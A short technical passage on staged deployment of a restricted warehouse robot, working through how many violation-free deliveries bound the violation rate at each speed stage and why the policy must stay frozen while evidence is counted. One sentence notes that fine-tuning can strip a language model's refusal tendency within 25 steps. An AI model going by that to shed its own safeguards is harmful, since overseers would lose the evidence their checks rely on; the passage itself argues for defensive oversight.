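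### Restoring freedom in stages

A system in a restricted mode has to leave it at some point. In a staged deployment, it regains speed or permissions step by step, and returns to the previous stage if violations rise. The warehouse robot might work at 0.5 metres per second after a spill, then at 0.8 and 1.2.

The length of each stage depends on how low the violation rate must be. If the robot has no violations in n independent deliveries, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 deliveries without a violation, or about three hours at 100 deliveries an hour. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995, or about 30 hours. Three stages at the stricter standard would take almost four days of continuous work, and longer if the robot makes fewer deliveries an hour at low speed. Recording near misses could shorten this,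 and trying each new stage on one robot in ten would limit the harm if the stage proved unsafe.

Staging holds capability back until there is evidence of safety, but it doesn't make safety recover sooner. It suits constraints whose violations are rare and easy to miss. But the evidence applies only to the policy that produced it. Fine-tuned language models can lose much of their tendency to refuse within 25 training steps, so a robot that keeps learning between deliveries could pass a stage with one policy and enter the next with a different one. Its policy has to stay frozen while the deliveries are counted, or the count has to restart after each update.
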